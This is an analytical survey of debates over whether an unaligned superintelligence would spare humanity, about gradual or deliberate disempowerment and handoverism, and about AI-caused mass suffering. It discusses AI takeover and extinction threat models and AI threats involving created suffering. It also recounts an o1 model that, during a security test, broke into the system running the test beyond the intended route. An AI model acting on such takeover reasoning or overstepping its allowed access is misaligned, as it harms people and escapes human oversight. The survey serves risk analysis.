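Yudkowsky's best-known contribution to this dispute is a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they could keep the Earth lit by leaving a gap that gave up only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion belonging to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to.

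Arnault could not give $77 to everyone, either. Even if he spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could buy fewer than three billion things, and there are far more possible things to buy. An AI would also have more possible things to spend on than it could fund, so a person can't count on a random gift from it.

Readers of the essay replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the example. Some added that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already has, not to receive a gift. Another reader imagined the AI answering that if it gave people an Earth, all its predecessor AI models would want one too. That is a fair challenge to the view that humanity's claim is obvious, though an AI with a billionth of its resources to give away could satisfy quite a few such requests.

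Yudkowsky explained that he meant the analogy narrowly. Arnault could spend $77 on a Lego set if he wanted to, but we can infer very little from his wealth about whether he wants to. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. These points refute the argument that an AI would spare people because the solar system is large, but not Christiano's argument, since he never claimed that an AI with no preference for saving people would save them just because it took few resources. Several readers complained that the essay did not engage with Christiano's argument.

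The essay also argues against hoping for an easygoing superintelligence that would take a few gigawatts and stop. AI companies want systems that can solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. Yudkowsky's example is o1, an OpenAI model that had to break into software during a security test, but the software failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model found an unintended way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the software, and made it output the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent at a task. But an AI could pursue its main goal persistently and still spare people if doing so took few resources.

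### A small preference or a small share

Whether it would make that exception depends on the form of its preferences as well as their strength. Suppose an AI gives people's welfare a billionth of the weight it gives paperclips. If the value of resources spent on each goal grows logarithmically, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, the AI does best to divide its resources in proportion to those weights. People then get about a billionth of the universe, which is more than enough to live on. If each extra unit is instead worth as much as the last, the AI does best to spend everything on whichever goal returns more per unit, and people may get nothing.

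A reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as losing eight million stars, so it would never kill everyone to gain the solar system. But a month's delay would lose it at least 1.5 billion stars, and a single day's delay about 50 million, so it would kill everyone to avoid a one-day delay.

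An AI can value people's lives quite highly by ordinary standards and still kill them, because the universe is so large. Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources, however large, to keep people alive. Many people are like this. Few would exterminate an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they could do a great deal of good with the galaxy. The logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering* look mildly encouraging, but they come from choices between one-line descriptions and might not carry over to an AI dividing up real galaxies.

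### An altered copy of humanity

Soares's reply to Christiano rests on his view that even slight care is almost as hard to achieve as alignment. He and Yudkowsky defend this view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this outcome, but use it to show how much damage one missing value could do.

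Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI will pick up a preference for every idea it encounters in training. They suspect that people's apparent tendency to acquire odd concerns this way is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if an AI came to care about people, its other preferences would distort how it acted on that concern. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise make some changes to it.

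Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways for slight care to go wrong. An AI might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They give these as examples of the many wrong targets near the right one, and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

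Most of these are much better arguments against a good future than against survival. People living under the frozen morality of the 2020s would at least be alive. The edited humanity is a harder case, and Soares told Christiano that he counts an AI that builds an "optimized" imitation of people as having killed the originals. That is reasonable if the AI does destroy the people who exist now. But respect for the wishes of weaker beings that already exist is a simple kind of care, and it would rule this out. It requires much less of an AI than a full understanding of human values, because the AI mostly has to leave people alone.

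Nobody has shown that training will produce that kind of care, or that it won't. The reader who supplied the point scores put the chance of it at about 1%, arguing that if developers had got that close to success, the AI would not have taken over. This seems too confident, because an AI could want people to live but want power more. Soares's claim that producing slight care is almost as hard as alignment is plausible if the care has to give people a wonderful future, but less convincing if it only has to keep them alive.

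### Payment from somewhere else

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody gave it a reason to, but people would find this difficult to do themselves. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking a deal. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers someone who has locked a paperclip-making AI in a box and offers to free it in return for half the universe. The offer gives the AI a reason to keep its word only if the person would have refused to free an AI that was going to cheat. The person would have to read the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would cheat, and Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

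An AI spreading through space could meet aliens, some of whom would trade for living humans. It might therefore keep people, or scans of their brains, to sell. Soares finds such a sale plausible, but notes that these people would already have died in the ordinary sense and would be relying on the compassion of strangers. The aliens would also have to want these particular humans back, when they could spend the same resources on a trillion other happy beings. Another suggestion is that the AI would spare people to show other superintelligences that it can be trusted, but sparing creatures that can neither help nor retaliate could instead make it look easy to exploit.

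A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate without any contact. Each works out how the other thinks and does something the other wants, because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. Suppose a civilization too far away ever to send a signal wants humans to survive. It makes some paperclips in its own region if it calculates that a typical paperclip-making AI would spare people in exchange. The AI reasons that such civilizations probably exist, so it spares people in order to be the kind of AI they make paperclips for. Christiano thinks arguments like this are quite strong when sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. Greenblatt adds that only a small fraction of powerful beings would need to care.

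Soares accepts that agents can cooperate in this way, but says a paperclip-maker would do so only if it ended up with more paperclips. He doubts that anyone would offer it the resources to make them. A civilization that wants flourishing lives can create them at home with fewer resources than it would need to ransom a planet from an AI elsewhere, and even a charitable one has many other causes to support.

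### Is this world a simulation?

The most detailed proposal for rewarding an AI for sparing people comes from David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose some civilizations like ours build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe. They could simulate worlds where an unaligned AI has just taken over, realistic enough that a young AI couldn't tell them from reality. If the simulated AI binds itself never to harm the people in its world, the simulation's creators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or puts off the decision while it investigates whether it is in a simulation, it gets at best a server to run on.

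An AI that takes over the real Earth then has to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the fraction of civilizations that succeed, *n* the number of simulations each of them runs, *R* the reward and *C* the cost of sparing people. If the AI treats itself as equally likely to be any of the AIs in its apparent position, it gains by sparing people when

*q* × *n* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

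Suppose each successful civilization runs one simulation and rewards the AI with ten planets for sparing people, while sparing them in reality means the AI gives up one planet. The AI should then spare people if more than one civilization in eleven succeeds. More simulations would lower that threshold. The formula also shows why Matolcsi regards his proposal as acausal trade in another form, because successful civilizations give up planets in exchange for the survival of people in failed ones.

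One planet is too little to offer, though, if sparing people delays the AI by a month, because the delay would lose it at least 1.5 billion stars. With a success rate of 10%, each successful civilization would have to give up more than nine times that many, which is about one part in seven billion of everything it owned and still a manageable amount.

One of Soares's objections is that an AI could tell it was in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build. Matolcsi agrees that this defeats simulations built with today's technology, but argues that a civilization spanning galaxies could succeed, since it would only have to fool an AI that hasn't yet grown very powerful. Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans and not, for example, making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that descendants of humans would have more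 reason than most to simulate this moment in history.

A more serious objection is that *q* may be very small. Soares suspects that the outcome may already be almost settled, so success would take something like 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. In that case *q* is about one in 4 × 10^22, and successful civilizations could not get even one star for the others by trading everything they had. Matolcsi finds odds that low hard to believe. He also argues that the count should include histories that split off from ours 200 years ago, when much less was settled.

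Somebody in the successful civilization would also have to want to make the trade. A person who thinks value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives would see giving up several planets to save one as a bad deal. Matolcsi says he would contribute anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. His argument has no obvious flaw, but it depends on the AI taking such reasoning seriously and acting on it before learning whether it is true. An AI whose goals concern only what happens in the world around it might ignore the offer.

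### When slight care would not save people

All of these motives might be too weak if the AI was in a hurry. The estimate that it would lose very little from a month's delay assumes that it values a galaxy equally whenever it gets it. If it discounted the future by 10% a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by nearly 1%, which is hundreds of millions of times more than one part in 64 billion. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

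Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to how much of the universe the AIs get as a group, but it can decide which of them gets it. If two rivals each double their industry every month, one that stops for a month to build shelters for people ends up half the size of the other. Both might prefer people to live but kill them anyway because neither could trust the other to slow down.

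Soares told Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Such an AI would have time to be generous, so Soares's expectation of human extinction depends even more on his view that the AI wouldn't care about people at all.

An AI only slightly stronger than humanity is dangerous for a similar reason. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because that was the only sure way to stop them fighting back. An AI that would give up a billionth of the universe to save people would not spare them if doing so lowered its chance of winning the universe by even one in a million. But mass killing could also lower its chances, because the AI could lose human allies while it still needed them.

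An AI might also have some special use for the Earth, such as turning it into a data centre, or might simply dislike people. Greenblatt thinks active hostility is unlikely but can't rule it out, because people feature so heavily in an AI's training. He also suggests that a mildly benevolent AI might never get around to saving anyone. People and organizations are bad at acting on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take almost no effort, though an AI that was already reorganizing a planet might find it easier to act on one.

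## Could humanity survive but lose control of its future for good?

An AI that acted on a slight concern for people would leave them alive but not in charge. They would have only what it gave them, with no say over the rest of the universe and no realistic way to gain one. People could also lose power without any AI seizing it, by letting machines take over one kind of work after another until human decisions stopped mattering. Either outcome would count as permanent disempowerment if people could never reverse it.

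### A small reserve among four billion galaxies

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov (2025) argues that people will probably live in comfort but without power if AI companies stay on their present course and soon build AGI (artificial general intelligence). Nesov defines AGI as AIs that can keep developing new technology without essential help from people.

He starts from how people treat animals. Species die out today largely because saving them is a burden on people, who have to notice the harm they are doing, agree to stop, and put up with any damage the animals cause. Farmed animals, by contrast, suffer because people get meat, milk and eggs from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from people. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that an AI would have no reason to keep people alive, but it also means that an AI would have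 no practical reason to make them miserable.

Nesov's argument also depends on the AI caring slightly whether people exist, perhaps because it was trained on human writing. He compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Few would let it die out or suffer if protecting it were completely safe and took almost no resources.

A superintelligence would need few of its resources to keep people comfortable, because it could supply every good and service that physics allows. The Sun alone gives off almost 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. Nesov sees no reason why an AI that had set aside resources for people would manage those resources badly. It could even leave people some problems to solve so that they still had something worthwhile to do.

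Territory is different, because no technology can create more of it. Nesov cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. The AI can't use any galaxy it gives to people, so an AI that cared only slightly about them would give them very little. If it kept all but a billionth of the total, people would get four galaxies, or about 400 billion stars, which is 50 for every person now alive.

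Nesov thinks this would limit people in two ways. First, the matter around one star can support only so much computation, and spreading a mind across several stars would slow it down, because signals take years to pass between them. People who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge would therefore be unable to. Second, after the stars have burned out, every civilization will have to live on stored resources, and one with a small store will have to shrink or end sooner. These limits matter a great deal to anyone who hoped that humanity's descendants would use most of the cosmic endowment, but they wouldn't trouble somebody who hoped for a few centuries of good health on a pleasant planet.

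### Would the reserve last?

One reader of Nesov's post called this outcome a very fragile equilibrium, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, quickly or slowly, and one that valued them slightly more would share real power with them.

How fragile this outcome is depends on the form of the AI's preferences. If the AI divides its resources in proportion to how much it cares about each thing, people could receive anything from one star to 1% of everything within reach and still be alive without power. One star is about one part in 4 × 10^20 of the total, so the larger share is four billion billion times the smaller, yet it would leave the AI in control of nearly everything. If the AI instead puts everything into whichever goal returns the most, a small change in how it values people could move them from nothing to a great deal. Even a larger share would not necessarily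 bring influence, since people could own four galaxies and still have no vote on what happened in the rest.

People would also have to survive until the AI was secure enough to be generous. Another reader suggested that an AI in a hurry might turn the biosphere into computing hardware first. A reply under the post agreed that the AI would have to decide to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve, but added that a stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the part of the first human society. This would kill everyone now alive but preserve what Nesov calls the future of humanity, which is everything that develops from present civilization, with or without biological humans. In the ordinary sense, humanity would have gone extinct and an AI would have made a new one. Nesov's forecast of "no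 extinction" is therefore less reassuring to people alive today than it sounds.

Nesov places most of the remaining danger in this period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. It could last longer than people expect, because the first AGIs might realize that they don't know how to make a superintelligence share their goals either, and push to halt its development. Superintelligence could then be delayed by decades, and meanwhile AGIs and people could fight each other with neither side safely ahead. The reader who called the equilibrium fragile expected any real AGI to favour racing ahead, because preferring one's own present values to a smarter successor's may be peculiar to humans. That view is hard to reconcile with instrumental convergence, since an agent usually achieves less of what it wants if it lets a successor replace its goals.

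Once the AIs were secure, the reserve would last only as long as they wanted it to. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that they abolished it, it would more likely than not be gone within 700,000 years, and its chance of lasting a billion years would be practically zero. A permanent reserve therefore requires AIs whose attitude to people almost never changes. Nesov thinks this is possible if they are competent and coordinated enough to stop values drifting in their own civilization and its descendants. But AIs that stable would also never decide to give power back, so humanity's loss of control would be permanent.

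Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, which suggests that no such arrangement can last. Their example is weaker here because the city's human residents would gain most of its property by breaking the law, while AIs that abolished a reserve of one part in a billion would gain almost nothing.

### When the economy, culture and the state stop needing people

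*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote, boycott and make other deliberate choices. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: none of these systems can work without people, so none can neglect them for long. AI could remove that need, and nobody has seen how the systems behave without it.

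About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies produce what people want. If AI does the work, the money stops going to workers. This can happen without any company intending it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to faster rivals. A company can also copy an AI for the price of more computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes human workers even easier to replace.

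Good wages in the meantime would not prove that workers were safe. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Owning shares might not preserve people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is much stronger evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could become poor.

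Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed human minds to do it. An ideology that destroyed its followers would usually disappear along with them. That limit weakens once AIs can also invent ideas, pass them on and choose among them. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Sydney spread partly because models could easily reproduce it. A few lines of instructions could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a later model from a different company.

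Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they can refuse. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. It could also detect a protest movement and break it up before it grew.

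The closest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource instead of its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for a fairly high standard of living but citizens have little political voice. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, although Norway still needs its citizens to do most of its work.

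### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues identify two problems with using one of these systems to protect the others. If companies stop paying wages, for example, the state could tax them and give everyone an income. But companies that are growing richer can spend some of their wealth on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. And even if the policy succeeds, people will have moved from depending on employers who need them to depending on a state that may not need them.

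*Position* recommends a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, and says governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, because voters are more powerful while the state still needs them. But the tax would make the state more dependent on AI for revenue, which is one of the changes Kulveit and colleagues fear.

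*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains why dependence on AI might be hard to reverse. As AI speeds up markets and military operations, people need more AI to keep pace. Eventually they can't remove it without risking collapse, much as a country can't switch off its power grid. A government that took AI out of its armed forces would be vulnerable to rivals that had kept theirs.

All this could happen while people grew richer. Suppose people's income starts at 99% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while the income of businesses that AIs run for one another starts at 1% and grows by 20%. After 28 years, each has about half of the economy. After 57 years, people have only 1%, although they are three times as rich as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways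 are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the modern states around them.

It would not help much if every AI faithfully served its user. A thousand delivery companies might all prefer to keep their human dispatchers. But if each company asked its own AI how to stay in business, each AI could truthfully answer that a company that keeps its dispatchers will go bankrupt if its competitors replace theirs. The dispatchers would then all lose their jobs, even though every AI gave good advice. Because the problem lies in the competition between users, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

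Alignment could still help more than this example suggests. A trustworthy AI could warn the companies where they were heading, draft an agreement among them and check that everyone kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues propose better tools for forecasting and bargaining, as well as AI delegates to represent people's interests. But the companies would have to want an agreement enough to give up the profits from breaking it.

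The early stages of losing control might not feel like a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with people working alongside AI assistants before they compete with AIs alone. During that period, people who use the assistants would be able to do more than before. The study also looks for a more immediate kind of disempowerment in people's interactions with AI, and describes the loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

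### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could go on until people struggled to meet their basic needs, a state they call absolute disempowerment. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food could become scarce while entertainment stayed cheap. In the invented economy above, people are three times as rich after 57 years, but the AI businesses have a hundred times their income. If those businesses push up the price of farmland and electricity tenfold, people can afford less than a third as much of either as they could at the start. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on, because selling to machines is more profitable.

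The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests that automated industries could come to sustain a whole economy without people, and that the industries' pollution, use of resources or wars could then kill everyone. Their waste heat could also make the Earth too hot for people.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument. To die out, people would have to lose their savings, their legal protection and every form of charity, even though feeding them would take a tiny share of such a rich economy. If AIs still obeyed their owners, some owners would surely tell them to grow food. Extinction becomes much more plausible if the AIs have stopped serving people, or if competing industries ruin the climate before anyone can stop them. The argument that people would lose their influence doesn't depend on either of these conditions.

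### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback loops that make things worse. In it, people lose economic power, which reduces their political power, which further reduces their economic power, and nobody effectively fights back. Jedlička thinks this leaves out most of what sociologists know about conflict. People also act on what they expect to happen. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could produce mass movements, new laws and violent conflict long before AI can run a society. Jedlička calls such a rupture a social singularity.

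Some signs of resistance have already appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, covers a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that change has also come more slowly than some people expected. He said that if believers in human displacement had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do now, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. He added that he could be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

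*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipated much of Jedlička's objection. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. They expect these measures to work only temporarily, because any rule that gives up valuable uses of AI gives companies a reason to get around it. Countries that held back could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries whose people had the least control. Ball's evidence is also weak against their argument, since in their model the labour market looks healthy until quite late.

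Jedlička is right that the drift is not inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues do not say that it is. But resistance has to come early. General strikes and mutinies work because the economy needs workers and the government needs soldiers, so they would achieve little after machines had replaced both groups. Conflict could also speed up automation. By Jedlička's own account, the success of the atomic bomb project led governments to spend much more on weapons research. A country that feared a war, or a revolt by its own citizens, might hand more decisions to AI to win.

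Politicians may have little time to think about any of this. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, predicts that governments will make much of their AI policy amid one emergency after another. Ball wrote it in his own name, not on behalf of OpenAI.

### Giving up control on purpose

People might also hand power to AI deliberately. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting this view often after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought disempowerment much better than everyone dying.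 According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

Others see it as an ideal. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own and humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that most of humanity has never consented to this, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean if an AI kept people comfortable but left them without control.

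Ball and Teslo had both publicly criticized such views before 25 November 2026, when Axios linked the views to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, that AIs might one day lead research and give humans orders, and that in one possible future economy AIs might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei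 has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

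Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should not give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would still be wrong even if it made decisions faster. He also said Mills's report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the report. Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, and argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

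The distinction Amodei drew is real, whatever he privately thinks. A passenger in a driverless car has chosen the destination and can take a different car tomorrow. But the distinction offers little protection against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which consists entirely of people delegating tasks. A parliament could reject rule by AI every year while AIs wrote its laws, ran the country's economy and advised members how to vote. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters would then keep the right to decide with little idea of what they were deciding. All the companies in the dispute are building systems that do more and more of people's work, so their leaders could sincerely oppose a handover and still help bring about something very like it.

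Mowshowitz (2026) is more pessimistic in *Being Against Handoverism*. He considers a handover a bad plan, but thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. He also thinks most AI companies have no better plan, though they know people don't want a handover. His criticism is fair, because "people should stay in control" is only a goal, and the executives who say it have not explained how people would control something far more intelligent than themselves.

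### Would it matter if life were good?

Supporters of handing control to AI often begin with driverless cars. They say that if statistics show machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all. They argue that, likewise, once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to let it take charge would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

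The comparison works for tasks with a goal that everyone shares. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and anyone can count them. But people disagree about how a society should balance freedom against safety, or the present against the future, and accident statistics can't settle those disagreements. An AI might predict a policy's effects far better than any voter, but voters would still have to decide whether they wanted the policy. A country can also bring back human drivers if driverless cars turn out to be dangerous.

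Still, losing control would not necessarily waste the future. An AI that shared people's values might use all 4 billion galaxies better than people would. Nesov expects any surviving human civilization to live under superintelligent government, even if people completely solve the alignment problem. His reserve is such a poor outcome because the AI keeps almost everything else for its own purposes. On this view, the harm comes from what the AI does with its power. But someone who values self-determination for its own sake would object even to a perfect AI ruler, much as Amodei objects to an efficient autocrat.

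How people lost control would also affect what they could expect afterwards. An AI that took power by force would already have overridden people's wishes once, and their comfort would depend on its goodwill. If people lost power gradually, there might be no ruler, and their comfort would depend on whether markets and governments kept providing for people who were no longer needed. Because the change would be slow, people might have years in which they could reverse it. A deliberate handover is the only one of the three routes in which people could examine the AI and set conditions first.

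That gives them good reason to be patient. Suppose people are 90% sure that an AI shares their values, and another century of study would raise this to 91%. Waiting a hundred years would put about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range. The extra percentage point would be worth about half a million times as much. Nesov goes further and suggests that humanity could wait a thousand years before building superintelligence. He argues that another disaster is unlikely to destroy humanity first, because almost all the dangers on that timescale are man-made, and a civilization able to enforce such a long pause could probably manage those too.

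The delay would be much harder on people alive today. Billions of them would die of old age or of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. They could avoid some of this by handing over power on a trial basis, with a vote every ten years on whether to take it back. This would not be permanent disempowerment as long as the vote was real. But after a few decades people might no longer know how to run their own hospitals, farms and power stations, and they would have to vote to keep the AI even if they disliked how it governed.

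## How could unaligned AI cause suffering on a vast scale?

An AI that kept people in a comfortable reserve would still control nearly everything outside it, and the people inside could infer little from their own comfort about what the AI did elsewhere. It might only make paperclips, or it might create minds that suffer, in far greater numbers than all the people who have ever lived. It could create them as a by-product of other work, as a tactic in a conflict, or because it had somehow come to want suffering.

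Nearly every version of the danger requires that artificial minds can suffer. The estimate of 10^25 minds around a single star assumes the minds run on computers. If one in a billion of them suffered, that would be 10^16 suffering minds, about 85,000 times the number of humans ever born. But nobody knows whether a computer can suffer. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on these dangers, says digital minds could suffer according to some theories of consciousness, but calls the idea philosophically controversial. If suffering needs living tissue, an AI could cause it on a vast scale only by breeding huge numbers of people or animals, and few goals would give it a reason to.

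If computer programs can suffer, an uncaring AI could cause suffering by accident. Sotala and Gloor point out that this is more likely if even simple programs can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model (a mind's picture of itself), such accidents should be rarer.

### Suffering as a by-product

Pain makes animals pull away from a flame and rest an injured leg. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have arrived at pain because it is the simplest way to make animals protect themselves. An AI that needed vast numbers of robots, or of smaller programs to do parts of its thinking, might build them to feel pain for the same reason. Writers call such programs suffering subroutines. Humans evolved empathy in groups whose members depended on one another, but an AI that ruled alone would depend on nobody, so it might have no reason to care how its workers felt.

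The workers might not even have good moments to make up for the bad ones. One psychological theory holds that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while joy encourages play, which gradually builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI that gave its workers fixed jobs and supplied everything they needed might have little use for joy. Sotala and Gloor therefore think it could fill its territory with minds that felt fear and pain but almost no pleasure. The theory is about human emotions, so applying it to these minds is a big stretch. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving from lesser to greater pleasure without suffering. If such minds worked equally well, an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either kind.

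Factory farming shows how indifference can cause suffering on a large scale. Farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, mostly without any wish to hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that slaveholders mostly permitted suffering for the sake of cheap labour, and that future rulers might treat digital workers the same way. But farmers and slaveholders exploited beings that could already suffer, whereas an AI would be designing its workers from scratch and could leave pain out if it had any reason to.

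Simulations are the other likely source of accidental suffering. An AI might simulate people to predict how they would react to something, in such detail that the simulated people were conscious. It could put them through one situation after another and delete them when it had finished. Bostrom calls this mind crime. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets, to estimate how common aliens are and how they are likely to behave. Each run could repeat the hunger, disease and predation of Earth's history. Helping the simulated animals would make the results less accurate.

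Mind crime is a risk only if accurate predictions require conscious simulations, which is far from certain. Weather forecasters don't simulate every molecule of air, and people often predict one another well without creating a second person in their heads. A capable AI would have reason to find similar shortcuts, since a detailed simulation uses far more computing power than a rough one.

A slight preference against suffering might also prevent most of this if painless methods worked almost as well. If they didn't, even a stronger preference might not be enough. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI whose goal is to maximize happiness minus suffering, and which accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Taking a month to design robots that couldn't suffer would lose about 2.6 × 10^20 potential lives, so the AI might decide to send robots that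 suffer rather than wait.

### Suffering as a tool

An AI might create suffering as leverage against another AI that aims to prevent it. Suppose one AI's goal is to make paperclips, and a second AI, built by a more successful team, aims to help people and other minds flourish. The first threatens to create a trillion minds in agony unless the second hands over ten galaxies. Creating those minds would not make any paperclips, but the first AI chooses this threat because its opponent aims to prevent suffering. If the opponent's only goal were to have staples, the first AI would threaten to destroy its staples instead.

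If one AI threatens another by saying it will create minds in agony, the suffering occurs only if the threat fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that carrying out such a threat leaves every side worse off, so they all have a reason to avoid it, but argues that the causes of war between rational opponents could also apply to AIs. The target might adopt a policy of refusing all threats, because giving in would invite more. The other AI might bind itself to carry out all its threats, because otherwise nobody would believe them. If each adopts its policy before learning of the other's, the threatening AI creates the minds even though neither AI wanted them.

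An AI might threaten to put a trillion minds in agony unless its opponent hands over ten galaxies, knowing that it may have to carry out the threat. Suppose it thinks the opponent is 90% likely to give in, and that carrying out the threat would use up one galaxy. On average it gains 8.9 galaxies by making the threat (90% of ten, minus 10% of one). If the AI is indifferent to suffering, the 10% chance of a trillion minds in agony matters to it only because it would lose a galaxy.

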